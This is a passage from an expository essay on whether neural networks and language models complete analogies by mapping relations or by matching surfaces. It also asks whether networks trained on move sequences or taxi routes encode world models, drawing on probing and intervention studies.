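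She could have reached many of her correct answers in 1981 either by comparing relations or by counting changes. A pair of changes equal in number but different in kind distinguished the two methods. In general, a test needs a case in which the relation gives a different answer from a simpler quantity, such as a count of changes or a measure of variety. Getting many new pictures right is no substitute, because these quantities work on new pictures too. Tests of analogy in language models need the same kind of control. The stretched scale means the answers should differ even if the subject perceives the simpler quantity unevenly.

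A parrot called Alex passed a test that he could not have solved by judging overall variety alone. He had learned the words "same" and "different", as well as words for colour, shape and material. When shown a pink plastic elephant and a brown plastic giraffe and asked what was the same, he could answer "material", although he did not know the word "plastic". The total amount of difference between the toys does not reveal whether they share a colour, shape or material. But Alex could have found the answer by measuring the difference in each of these separately, so even this result does not prove that he represented sameness as a relation.

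Penn and colleagues have a further objection, which would apply even if he did. Sameness has no distinct roles, because if one toy is the same as another, the second is the same as the first. Most analogies depend on relations such as chasing or loving, in which it matters who does what to whom. The only animal they thought might have mastered such an analogy was Sarah, who judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody had repeated that result.

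Relations with roles would also make better tests, because swapping the roles leaves variety unchanged. An experimenter could show an animal a film of a circle chasing a square and reward it for touching the circle, then show a square chasing a circle. Both films contain the same two shapes, so their entropy is equal. An animal that had learned to touch the chaser would now touch the square, while one that had learned to touch the circle would do so again. The animal might instead have learned to touch whichever shape was on the left, so the chase would have to run in both directions.

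## Whether neural networks map relations or match surfaces

Researchers can record and change any number inside a neural network, so they can investigate whether a language model that completes an analogy has matched the roles in two situations or only found similar words. They cannot look inside a baboon in the same way to see whether it represents sameness as a relation. Critics who say that networks match new inputs to old ones are partly right, because networks make comparisons both when they process a sentence and when they learn.

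### How networks compare things

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer gives each word (or part of a word) a list of numbers called an activation vector, then moves information between these vectors through an operation called attention. From each word's vector, the network computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key measures how well they match. The better the match, the more of the second word's value goes into the first word's new vector.

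If *q* is the query, *k*<sub>i</sub> is the key of word *i*, and each has *d* numbers, the weight on word *i* is

exp(*q*·*k*<sub>i</sub>/√*d*) ÷ the sum of exp(*q*·*k*<sub>j</sub>/√*d*) over all the words *j*.

Dividing by √*d* keeps the dot products from growing with the number of entries in the vectors, and the rest of the formula makes the weights positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose a model is processing "Fido chased Fluffy", and the query for "Fluffy" is (1, 2, 0, 1). Here *d* is 4, so √*d* is 2.

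| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| chased | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Fluffy | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

"Fluffy" gets two-thirds of its input from "chased", although the two words have little in common. The query from "Fluffy" matches the key from "chased" because training shaped the weights that turn words into queries and keys. A query could also match words with the same spelling, the same meaning or a particular grammatical role. A transformer has many attention units, called heads, and each makes its own comparison.

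Learning also involves comparison. Pedro Domingos proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that we can write a trained network's output for a new input *x* as

*f*(*x*) = *b* + the sum of *a*<sub>i</sub>*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) over all the training examples *x*<sub>i</sub>.

*K* measures similarity, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the weight on example *i*, and *b* is what the network would have produced before training. Such a program resembles the photo program, but uses every stored photo instead of only the nearest.

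The proof follows one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights slightly to reduce its errors. Let ∇*f*(*x*) list how much the output for *x* would change if each weight increased slightly. To correct the network's output for example *i*, training moves the weights along ∇*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>). This changes the output for *x* in proportion to the dot product ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), so an example influences a new input to the extent that the same weights matter to both. *K* is the total of these dot products over all of training. The result is exact only for infinitely small steps, so it is an approximation for the steps used in practice.

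The catch is that training changes the weights, and the measure of similarity changes with them. Suppose a tiny network computes *u*₁*v*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 for a wolf's muzzle and −1 for a husky's, and *x*₂ is 1 for snow and −1 for grass. The similarity between two photos *x* and *y* at any moment is then

(*u*₁² + *v*₁²)*x*₁*y*₁ + (*u*₂² + *v*₂²)*x*₂*y*₂.

If all four weights start at 0.5, each bracket is 0.5, and a new photo of a husky on snow has a similarity of 0 to both a wolf on snow and a husky on grass. If training raises the first bracket to 2 and lowers the second to 0.1, the similarity to the wolf falls to −1.9 and the similarity to the other husky rises to 1.9, because the network has learned to compare muzzles and disregard snow.

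The weights *a*<sub>i</sub> are also unusual because they depend on the new input, *x*. In an ordinary program of this kind they are constants, but here each is an average over training that gives more influence to the moments when *x* and *x*<sub>i</sub> were most similar. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) restates the theorem to make this easier to see. At each moment in training, its formula multiplies the network's error on each example by that example's current similarity to *x*, and builds up the output from these products.

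The theorem cannot settle whether networks match surfaces or relations, because it would hold both for a network that had learned to compare backgrounds and for one that had learned to compare who chased whom.

### From king and queen to scrambled alphabets

The first famous evidence that networks capture relations came in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig completed analogies by adding and subtracting the word vectors that a network had learned. Suppose one number in each vector measures royalty and another maleness, with king at (9, 9), man at (1, 9) and woman at (1, 1). King minus man plus woman is then (9, 1), which is where queen should be. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had proposed the same method for animals forty years earlier, but without vectors learned from text.

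The test usually excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that without this rule, the nearest word is often one of those in the question. The step from man to woman can be so short that adding it to king gives a point still closer to king than to queen. Some of the successes therefore came only from queen being the remaining word most similar to king.

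Large language models reopened the question. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings like Copycat's and a text version of Raven's matrices (recounted in Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Webb and his colleagues concluded that the ability to draw analogies had emerged from training on text.

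Language models have seen the alphabet in order many times, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested them on alphabets with the letters reordered or replaced by other symbols. In these 2024 tests, the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply on the altered alphabets, while people did about as well as on the ordinary one. The human comparison group had 136 people, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026).

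Webb and his co-authors replied in 2025 that models did better on scrambled alphabets when they could run code to help with operations such as counting. Someone who understands "replace the last letter with the one two places later" can still lose count in an unfamiliar alphabet. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) gives an explanation less favorable to the models, that those it examined had no abstract representation of the relations "previous" or "next".

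Long and colleagues gave the scrambled-alphabet test to five newer models. If the alphabet begins *m, q, a, t, z*, and *mqa* changes to *mqt*, then *qat* should change to *qaz*. A harder version uses every second letter of the alphabet. Each model answered 600 problems of each kind.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
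| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People averaged 51.5% on the harder version in Webb's 2025 study, and four of the five models beat that figure. Not all language models now show the drop that Lewis and Mitchell found. The weaker models failed more on some tasks than on others. Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right, far below its average, when it had to replace the one letter that broke a sequence of every second letter. This suggests trouble with particular operations more than with unfamiliar alphabets, though accuracy alone cannot confirm it. Long and colleagues also used only one scrambled alphabet.

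AI systems proved several long-open theorems in 2026. A system that could only return the nearest stored proof could not have done this, but the proofs do not show whether the systems mapped relations from other problems or found their arguments in some other way.

### When a probe finds the wrong thing

Researchers who look inside a model can also mistake a simpler quantity for a relation. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3, a family of open models, for parallels between stories that illustrate the same proverb and between phrases in Augustine's sermons that mirror one another, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The probes ranked candidates by how parallel they were to a given story or phrase, and scored 1 if they put every true parallel ahead of the rest.

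The best probe scored 0.93 on the sermons, but the models scored only about 0.18 when the researchers asked them to rate the phrases. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the models encode the parallels but fail to use them. However, a baseline that used only the distance between two phrases in the sermon scored 0.98. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and vectors computed from a whole sermon can carry information about position. The researchers had removed that clue from their questions by shuffling the candidates. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore reflect a difference in the available clues rather than knowledge of rhetoric that the models fail to use.

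Position could not help with the stories, which were separate texts. The best probe scored 0.35 on them, barely above the 0.32 from measuring the closeness of the stories' vectors without training. The Llama models also scored about 0.35 when asked. These results fit a weak closeness of features better than alignment of relations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 on the stories when asked, so some models can detect a shared moral. The study did not probe those two models or change any model's internal state, so it leaves open how the better models do this.

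### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, did intervene. They gave three open models prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model could name both authors when asked directly, so ignorance could not explain its failures. They also dropped any that the model could complete without the first pair, since a simple association between "1984" and "George Orwell" could explain those successes.

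They then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to earlier words, one word at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer, so those words evidently carried the information needed to produce it.

To find out what information a word's vector carried, the researchers copied it into a new prompt that led the model to describe it. Facts about Jane Austen were equally easy to recover whether or not the model had completed the analogy correctly, but the relation "author of" was much easier to recover when it had. The new prompt also named the other member of the pair, but if the model had worked out the relation afresh from the two names, it should have done so equally well for successes and failures, since it knew the facts in both cases.

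In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the first pair in a failed analogy with a pair from a successful one that used the same relation. This corrected between 32% and 38% of the failures, depending on the model. For the remaining failures, they copied the vector for the second item, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as", which corrected 26% to 38% of them. They tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, so this result probably overstates how well the method works. The copied vector contained facts about Austen as well as the relation.

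Even so, in some failures the model seems to encode the relation but not apply it to the new item. People tend to have more trouble noticing the relation than applying it. Most could apply the general's solution to the tumour problem once they had a hint.

Lee and colleagues also tested models on stories. Given an original story, each model had to choose between an analogous story, which had a similar structure, and a distractor, which mentioned similar things. For every word in the original, the researchers found the word with the closest vector in each of the other two stories, and counted the pairs of words that were each other's closest match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". The original had more such pairs with the analogous story when models chose correctly, and usually had more with the distractor when they chose wrongly.

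This resembles structure-mapping, and the count follows Gentner's one-to-one rule, but it does not check her other rule, that paired items must play the same roles. It measures only closeness between vectors, and nobody altered the pairings to see whether the choice would change. The experiments with authors are better evidence that models use relations, while the results with stories show only that success is associated with a particular kind of closeness.

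### Two sets of things with the same relations

A network trained on natural text has learned so many associations that it is hard to rule them all out. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer on invented facts. The standard version had two sets of ten items. Every ordered pair in the first set had a relation, and the corresponding pair in the second set had the same one. For example, if relation 17 led from item 1 to item 2, it also led from item 11 to item 12.

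The training data included most of the correspondences, written with a special symbol *f*. A network might learn that 1 *f* leads to 11 and 2 *f* leads to 12, without being shown 3 *f*. Because the names were arbitrary, the network could answer 13 for 3 *f* only by discovering that item 13 stood in the same relations within its set as item 3 did within the other.

The network first learned the stated facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later completed the missing correspondences. It failed when the researchers allowed only 100 kinds of relation, too few to tell the items apart reliably by their roles, and it did worse as they broke the match between the sets. Both results suggest that it was using the relations. With one correspondence in ten held out, it could in principle have found the answer by elimination, but that would not explain why it failed with only 100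 kinds of relation.

The network's vectors for corresponding items moved closer together before it began to answer correctly. The researchers measured this by summing the squared distances between counterparts. The vector for *f* then came to resemble the step from each item to its counterpart, so the network could find the answer by adding *f* to the item, much as in the king and queen example.

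These two measures are evidence for different things. Suppose three items lie at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and their counterparts lie at (4, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 1). The same step, (4, 1), leads from each item to its counterpart, a squared distance of 17. Shifting the whole second set so that the step becomes (2, 0) reduces the squared distance to 4, but the two sets match just as well as before. Closeness alone is therefore poor evidence that the sets are aligned. A single step that works for every item is better evidence, because it preserves the arrangement.

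Minegishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, a pretrained language model, when they described two small sets in the prompt. The representations of counterparts moved closer together in the later layers as the correct answer became more probable. They acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. Their training experiments are stronger evidence that networks align relations than the Gemma measurements are, because in training they varied the relations themselves and observed the effect on the answers.

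### Chairs and sofas

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) found a mechanism that does not require aligning items by their roles. They use "analogy" to mean inferring that things with some properties in common share another. For example, if chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and sofas are furniture, then chairs are probably furniture too.

For a simplified transformer, Xu and colleagues proved that training on all three premises together makes the vectors for the two items point in almost the same direction. Because the vectors for sofa and chair are then nearly the same, a network that has learned to answer "furniture" for sofa gives the same answer for chair. The two vectors start out unrelated and become alike because the words share a property in the training data. "Surface matching" would be a misleading name for this, since the similarity doesn't come from how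 the words look or sound.

The order of training matters. In one order, a network learned what chairs and sofas are for, and then that sofas are furniture. In the other, it learned what chairs are for and that sofas are furniture before learning that sofas are for resting. The table shows how often networks drew the right conclusion about the chair, or about its equivalent in invented data.

| Network | Category learned last | Shared use completed last |
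|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, on invented facts | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75% | 34% |

Each network was trained on the same facts in either order. Someone who remembered those facts could reason to the conclusion whichever order they came in. The network apparently couldn't when the shared use came last, because it learned the sofa's category before its vectors for chair and sofa had become alike, and learning the sofa's use afterwards did not bring them close enough together. In GPT-2, the similarity of the two vectors was 0.80 when the category came last and 0.43 when the shared use came last, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

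Networks showed the same weakness when chaining two facts. A network that learned that *a* leads to *b* and that *b* leads to *c* could not infer that *a* leads to *c* unless the training data also stated that *b* leads to *b*. That extra fact made the vectors for *a* and *b* similar, so what the network had learned about *b* carried over to *a*. GPT-2 succeeded on 99.7% of cases when the training data included the extra fact and on none when it didn't.

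This strongly supports closeness of features as the explanation, at least for this kind of inference, and comes near to the claim that drawing an analogy is only detecting a similarity. But closeness does not explain everything in the larger models. Llama's vectors were slightly more alike after training on all the premises together than after training with the category last, yet it drew the right conclusion less often (73% of cases, compared with 86%). Closeness also could not determine who chased whom.

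### Changing the rule inside a model

The clearest interventions concern a pattern even simpler than a chase. A prompt contains three-word groups, each made from two unrelated words, that follow either the pattern ABA, as in "lamp, river, lamp", or ABB, as in "lamp, river, river". The model must complete a new group. Both patterns use one word twice and another once, so their entropy is the same, about 0.92 bits. Measuring variety might explain much of what baboons do, but a model could not use it to distinguish these patterns.

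Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the task through Llama 3 70B and found three stages. Attention heads in the early layers convert each word into a variable, such as A or B, according to which other words it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern. Later heads retrieve the word that the predicted variable stands for.

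If the middle heads carry the rule and not the words, their output should work in a prompt with entirely different words. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this by recording the output of those heads while a model processed ten examples, then inserting it into a prompt with one example. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA reached 83% whether or not the two prompts shared words. Output from a prompt with different words gave about two-thirds of the benefit in Gemma 2-2B and about half in Qwen 3-4B, so the middle heads in those two models seem to carry some information about the particular words as well as the rule.

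Wessel also gave Gemma a prompt with two words and no examples, so it had no rule to follow, and replaced the outputs of the model's middle and later heads with outputs from other prompts. With outputs from a prompt containing ABA examples, the model repeated the first word in 56% of cases, and with outputs from ABB examples, it repeated the second word in 73%. Gemma's own prompt was the same each time, so the inserted outputs determined which rule it followed.

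That is strong evidence that the model represents a relation, but the relation is only sameness, and a model can finish the task by copying a word. Models may handle richer relations differently. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied relations such as being the opposite of something, using questions in English, in another language and in multiple-choice form. They looked for the attention heads that most influenced the answer and, separately, for the heads whose output depended on the relation regardless of format. In each of the four models they tested, the top twenty heads of each kind had at most four in common.

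They then tried to steer Llama 3.1 70B towards giving the opposite of "salty" in a prompt that otherwise led it to translate the word into French. A vector taken from the influential heads during multiple-choice questions mainly made the model more likely to print an opening bracket, as if it were about to choose option (a). A vector taken from the other heads during the same questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The model therefore had a representation of oppositeness that was fairly independent of format, but it seemed to rely mostly on heads that mixed the relation with the question's format. Finding the more abstract representation is not enough to meet the exploitation condition, since the model's ordinary success may not depend on it.

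### What decides which method a network learns

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to see when the networks would learn the rule. To test whether a network used the roles, they swapped its internal state for one role with its state for the other and left the words unchanged. A network that used the roles should give the answer that would be right under the opposite rule.

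When any word could play either role in training, the swap had this effect in 98% of cases. The researchers then made some words appear only as A and others only as B, so that a network could succeed by learning which words were which. When every word was restricted in this way, the swap had almost no effect, yet the networks still answered nearly every ordinary question correctly. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, such networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but passed with larger vocabularies. More rules also helped. With 100 words, the swap worked 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten.

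Li and Webb found that the comparison built into attention was not necessary. When they replaced the dot product between queries and keys with a small learned network, the model still worked about 90% of the time. When they removed attention altogether, it worked every time but took about twice as many training steps to reach its best accuracy. Whether a network uses relations seems to depend less on how its parts make comparisons than on whether its training data let it succeed without using relations.

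Whether a network maps relations can also depend on how long it has been trained. Networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 words reached 95% accuracy while the swap still had little or no effect, so they were finding the answers without using the roles. When Li and Webb trained them far longer, the effect of the swap rose sharply. The networks had changed their method after they were already answering accurately, and their scores on ordinary questions would hardly have shown the change.

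## Whether a network trained on sequences contains a map of its world

A network that correctly predicts a taxi's next turn may or may not contain anything like a street map, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Researchers usually ask whether the network has a "world model", a phrase they use in several senses.

### What would count as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer testable criteria. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a network that turns camera pictures of the living room into motor commands. Here the world is the room, and the world model, if there is one, is a state inside the network that gives the robot's position on a simple floor plan.

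Let *w* be the state of the room, *α*(*w*) the picture of it, *f*₁ the first part of the network, and *φ*(*w*) the robot's true place on the floor plan. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, for which

*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*)

holds at least approximately. A complicated *g* could work out the robot's place by itself, and then the credit would belong to *g* and not to the network.

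The match must also not follow trivially from the data or the task. If every picture came with the robot's coordinates attached, finding them inside the network would reveal nothing about what it had learned. The same is true if the network's task was to output the coordinates, because it would have to contain them just before the output. The rest of the network must also use the state. If we alter the state to indicate a different place on the floor plan, the motors should move the robot in a way that suits that place.

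The condition about data excludes more than one might expect, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough geographic information. Finding that a language model's vectors encode the locations of cities may therefore reveal little about what the model learned beyond those counts.

These criteria concern what is inside a network, not how well it performs. Li and colleagues would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe if it played perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table. The criteria are also weaker than those for modelling in the sense used so far, because a network meets them if it encodes the current state of the world, even if it cannot work out what would follow from an action.

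### Othello

Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), made such questions popular. In Othello, two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board and capture opposing pieces by trapping them in a line. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board, and it learned to produce legal moves. A non-linear probe could read the board's contents from the network's activation vectors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that when the researchers altered the vectors to encode a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match it.

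Linear probes did badly at first because they looked for black and white pieces. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network instead encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these categories worked, and adding a vector was enough to control the network's moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

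In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues proposed a rival reading, that the network learned a "bag of heuristics". One such rule might be that when someone plays at the end of a row, an occupied square next to the new piece has probably changed hands. The two readings are compatible up to a point, since a network could use hundreds of local rules to work out the board and then use the board to choose a move. They differ on unusual positions, where local rules are likely to fail. Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT has a world model and also relies on brittle rules.

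### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names a start and a destination and then lists the turns between them, such as north, north-east, east. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers slightly altered the distances, and a third from random walks. The sequences don't give the taxi's location after the start, so a network would have to keep track of it.

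All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs. The third, the best of the three, produced valid routes 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. We would have to follow the game for many more moves to detect that the program isn't tracking the board.

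They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, have the same legal continuations. A compression score measures how well a network's predictions match this rule, with 1 as a perfect result. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10.

Next they tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their method used real streets and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map included streets that were supposed to run north-west but pointed east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, as often as the network made errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just randomly mislabelled turns.

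A good map helps a traveler find another way when the planned route is blocked. To test whether the networks could reroute, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time with half its turns replaced, but only 51% of the time with three-quarters replaced. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

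### Opening the network

That conclusion came from the network's outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk network, which has 48 layers and activation vectors of 1,600 numbers. To get a direction for each intersection, they averaged the vectors from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. On new rides, the nearest average at layer 18 identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time.

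To find out whether the network used this information, they moved the taxi's encoded position. They picked two intersections, *X* and *T*, each one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the activation vector *h* at layer 11 to

*h* + 1.5*u*<sub>T</sub> − 1.5*u*<sub>X</sub>,

where *u*<sub>T</sub> and *u*<sub>X</sub> are the directions for the two intersections. A network that relied on the encoded position should now make the turn that leads from *T* to the destination. In 200 trials it did so 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections. In a larger set of trials, the change worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

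A map has to record how places are connected, as well as the places themselves. To test whether the network had learned these connections, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction then grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of nearly 9,000 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained a probe for each of the eight compass directions to identify the intersection reached by turning that way. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

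The network seems to use these connections to keep track of the taxi. When the researchers erased its record of earlier positions during rides of about thirty turns, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the last six positions in place, accuracy was 91.7%. So the network updates a recent position instead of working through the whole list of turns each time.

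They also found what they call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the activation vectors that together encode the bearing of the destination. They could read the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a bearing they chose, the taxi went that way for the next twelve turns, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

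### Why a good map could produce bad routes

The network represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space. About 90% of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions, so they overlap, which is called superposition. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the network's errors to interference between the overlapping directions.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the direction for intersection *P* is (1, 0) and the direction for *Q* is (0.6, 0.8), and we read the taxi's position by taking the dot product of the network's state with each. The taxi is at *P*, and unrelated activity adds (−0.5, 2) to the state.

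| Signal for *P* | State after the noise | Score for *P* | Score for *Q* | Position read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (9.5, 2) | 9.5 | 7.3 | *P* |
| (4, 0) | (3.5, 2) | 3.5 | 3.7 | *Q* |

The noise is the same in both rows, but it causes a mistake only when the signal is weak. If a northward street leaves *Q* but not *P*, the network may then wrongly send the taxi north from *P*.

In the real network, the signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such moments made up 0.1% of moments in ordinary rides, which wandered but typically started nine turns from their destination. In the test behind the strange map, they made up 5.4% of moments and accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Forced detours have the same effect, because the turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability usually leads away from the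 destination.

Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to have similar directions, and 91% of intersections lie closest to the average for their own group. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. If two intersections both allow turns to the north and east, a network that confuses them will still make a legal turn, and the record of recent positions can then correct the mistake. When the network recovered from a slip, the wrong intersection typically allowed all the same turns as the correct one. In one common kind of harmful slip, the two typically shared only a third of their legal turns.

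If the errors occur because the network does not track the taxi's position correctly, supplying the true position should reduce them. After every turn, the researchers added the direction representing the true intersection. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the detour test from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

They also re-examined what the compression score measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

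### How far the evidence goes

This explanation also fits the control experiment with mislabelled turns, which imitated a driver who knows where she is but occasionally names the wrong turn. A driver who thinks she is at a different intersection will make turns that are legal there, and anyone who draws those turns from her true position will draw impossible streets. A control in which the driver was sometimes wrong about her location would have been a closer comparison.

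The evidence suggests that the random-walk network has a good map but tracks position unreliably. High decoding accuracy doesn't show this, because Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three networks, and two of those failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour. A direction that is better for reading the position is also not always better for changing what the network does. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues' trained probe read the position with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for their averages, but moving the taxi along the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averages.

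The network's layout of Manhattan calls for similar caution. Beckmann and colleagues could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly from the direction that represents it in the network, but the same method recovered about half of the variation from an untrained network of the same design. Some of the layout therefore came from the data without any training, as Li and colleagues warn can happen. Beckmann and colleagues also did not show that the network uses the layout.

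A sceptic could also object that moving the taxi's encoded position leaves the map unchanged. A network with a separate rule for every intersection and neighbouring destination would pass that test without using any relation between places. To establish exploitation in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's sense, researchers would have to distort the connections and show that navigation gets worse in proportion. The experiment in which researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn comes closer, because the outcome depended on where the street leads. This result and the finding that the network derives each position from earlier ones make a reasonable case that the network uses the connections.

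That experiment also has a weakness. Two smaller networks trained on random walks did better in the detour test, but the correct next intersection was among the top five for only 40% and 17.5% of streets. Beckmann and colleagues respond that success in the experiment is evidence of a map, but failure is not evidence against one, because the set-up gives the network only one earlier position to work from. This is plausible, and the separate probes for each turn did find the connections in both networks. Still, success should persuade a sceptic less if failure would not have counted against a map.

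The repair is also incomplete, since 28% of the detour rides failed even with constant reminders of the taxi's position. The reminders were modest changes at one layer, so stronger ones might have prevented more failures, but the remaining failures could also come from faults in the map.

The network is modelling, by the definition used for the street map, when it works out where the taxi is, because it receives the location only at the start. The compass favours turns towards the destination, but none of these experiments shows the network planning a route by comparing alternatives before the taxi sets off.

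### Playing chess against an adversary

The Manhattan networks failed on detours that Vafa and colleagues had not designed to cause illegal turns. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for failures directly. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, then played against them with a program that chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

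The program found illegal replies from every network. One network had learned from ten million random games and made legal moves in more than 99.7% of ordinary test positions, yet the program forced an illegal move after 97% of 1,000 openings. A network trained on sixteen million human games seemed more reliable, with illegal moves forced after under 40% of openings, but the rate rose to 86% when games began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess do not change at that point.

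Probes could often read the correct board when a network made an illegal move. When Balogh and Jelasity chose moves to confuse the probe, the networks trained on the most games still made illegal moves, but only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. A mistaken board therefore cannot explain most of the errors. Training a network to encode the board in addition to predicting moves made almost no difference.

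Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks the board plays no causal role in choosing moves. As further evidence, they report that the change to a vector that would most improve the probe's reading is almost perpendicular to the change that would most improve the predicted move. But two random directions in 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular too. Their probes also read only the last layer, and in the Manhattan network, changing the encoded position worked best at layer 11 of 48. A chess network might use the board in early layers and carry only a trace of it to the last. To rule that out, they would need to alter the encoded board at earlier layers and find that the moves stayed the same.

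### Orbits and forces

A network could accurately model one aspect of its world and miss the aspect that explains it. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's force law.

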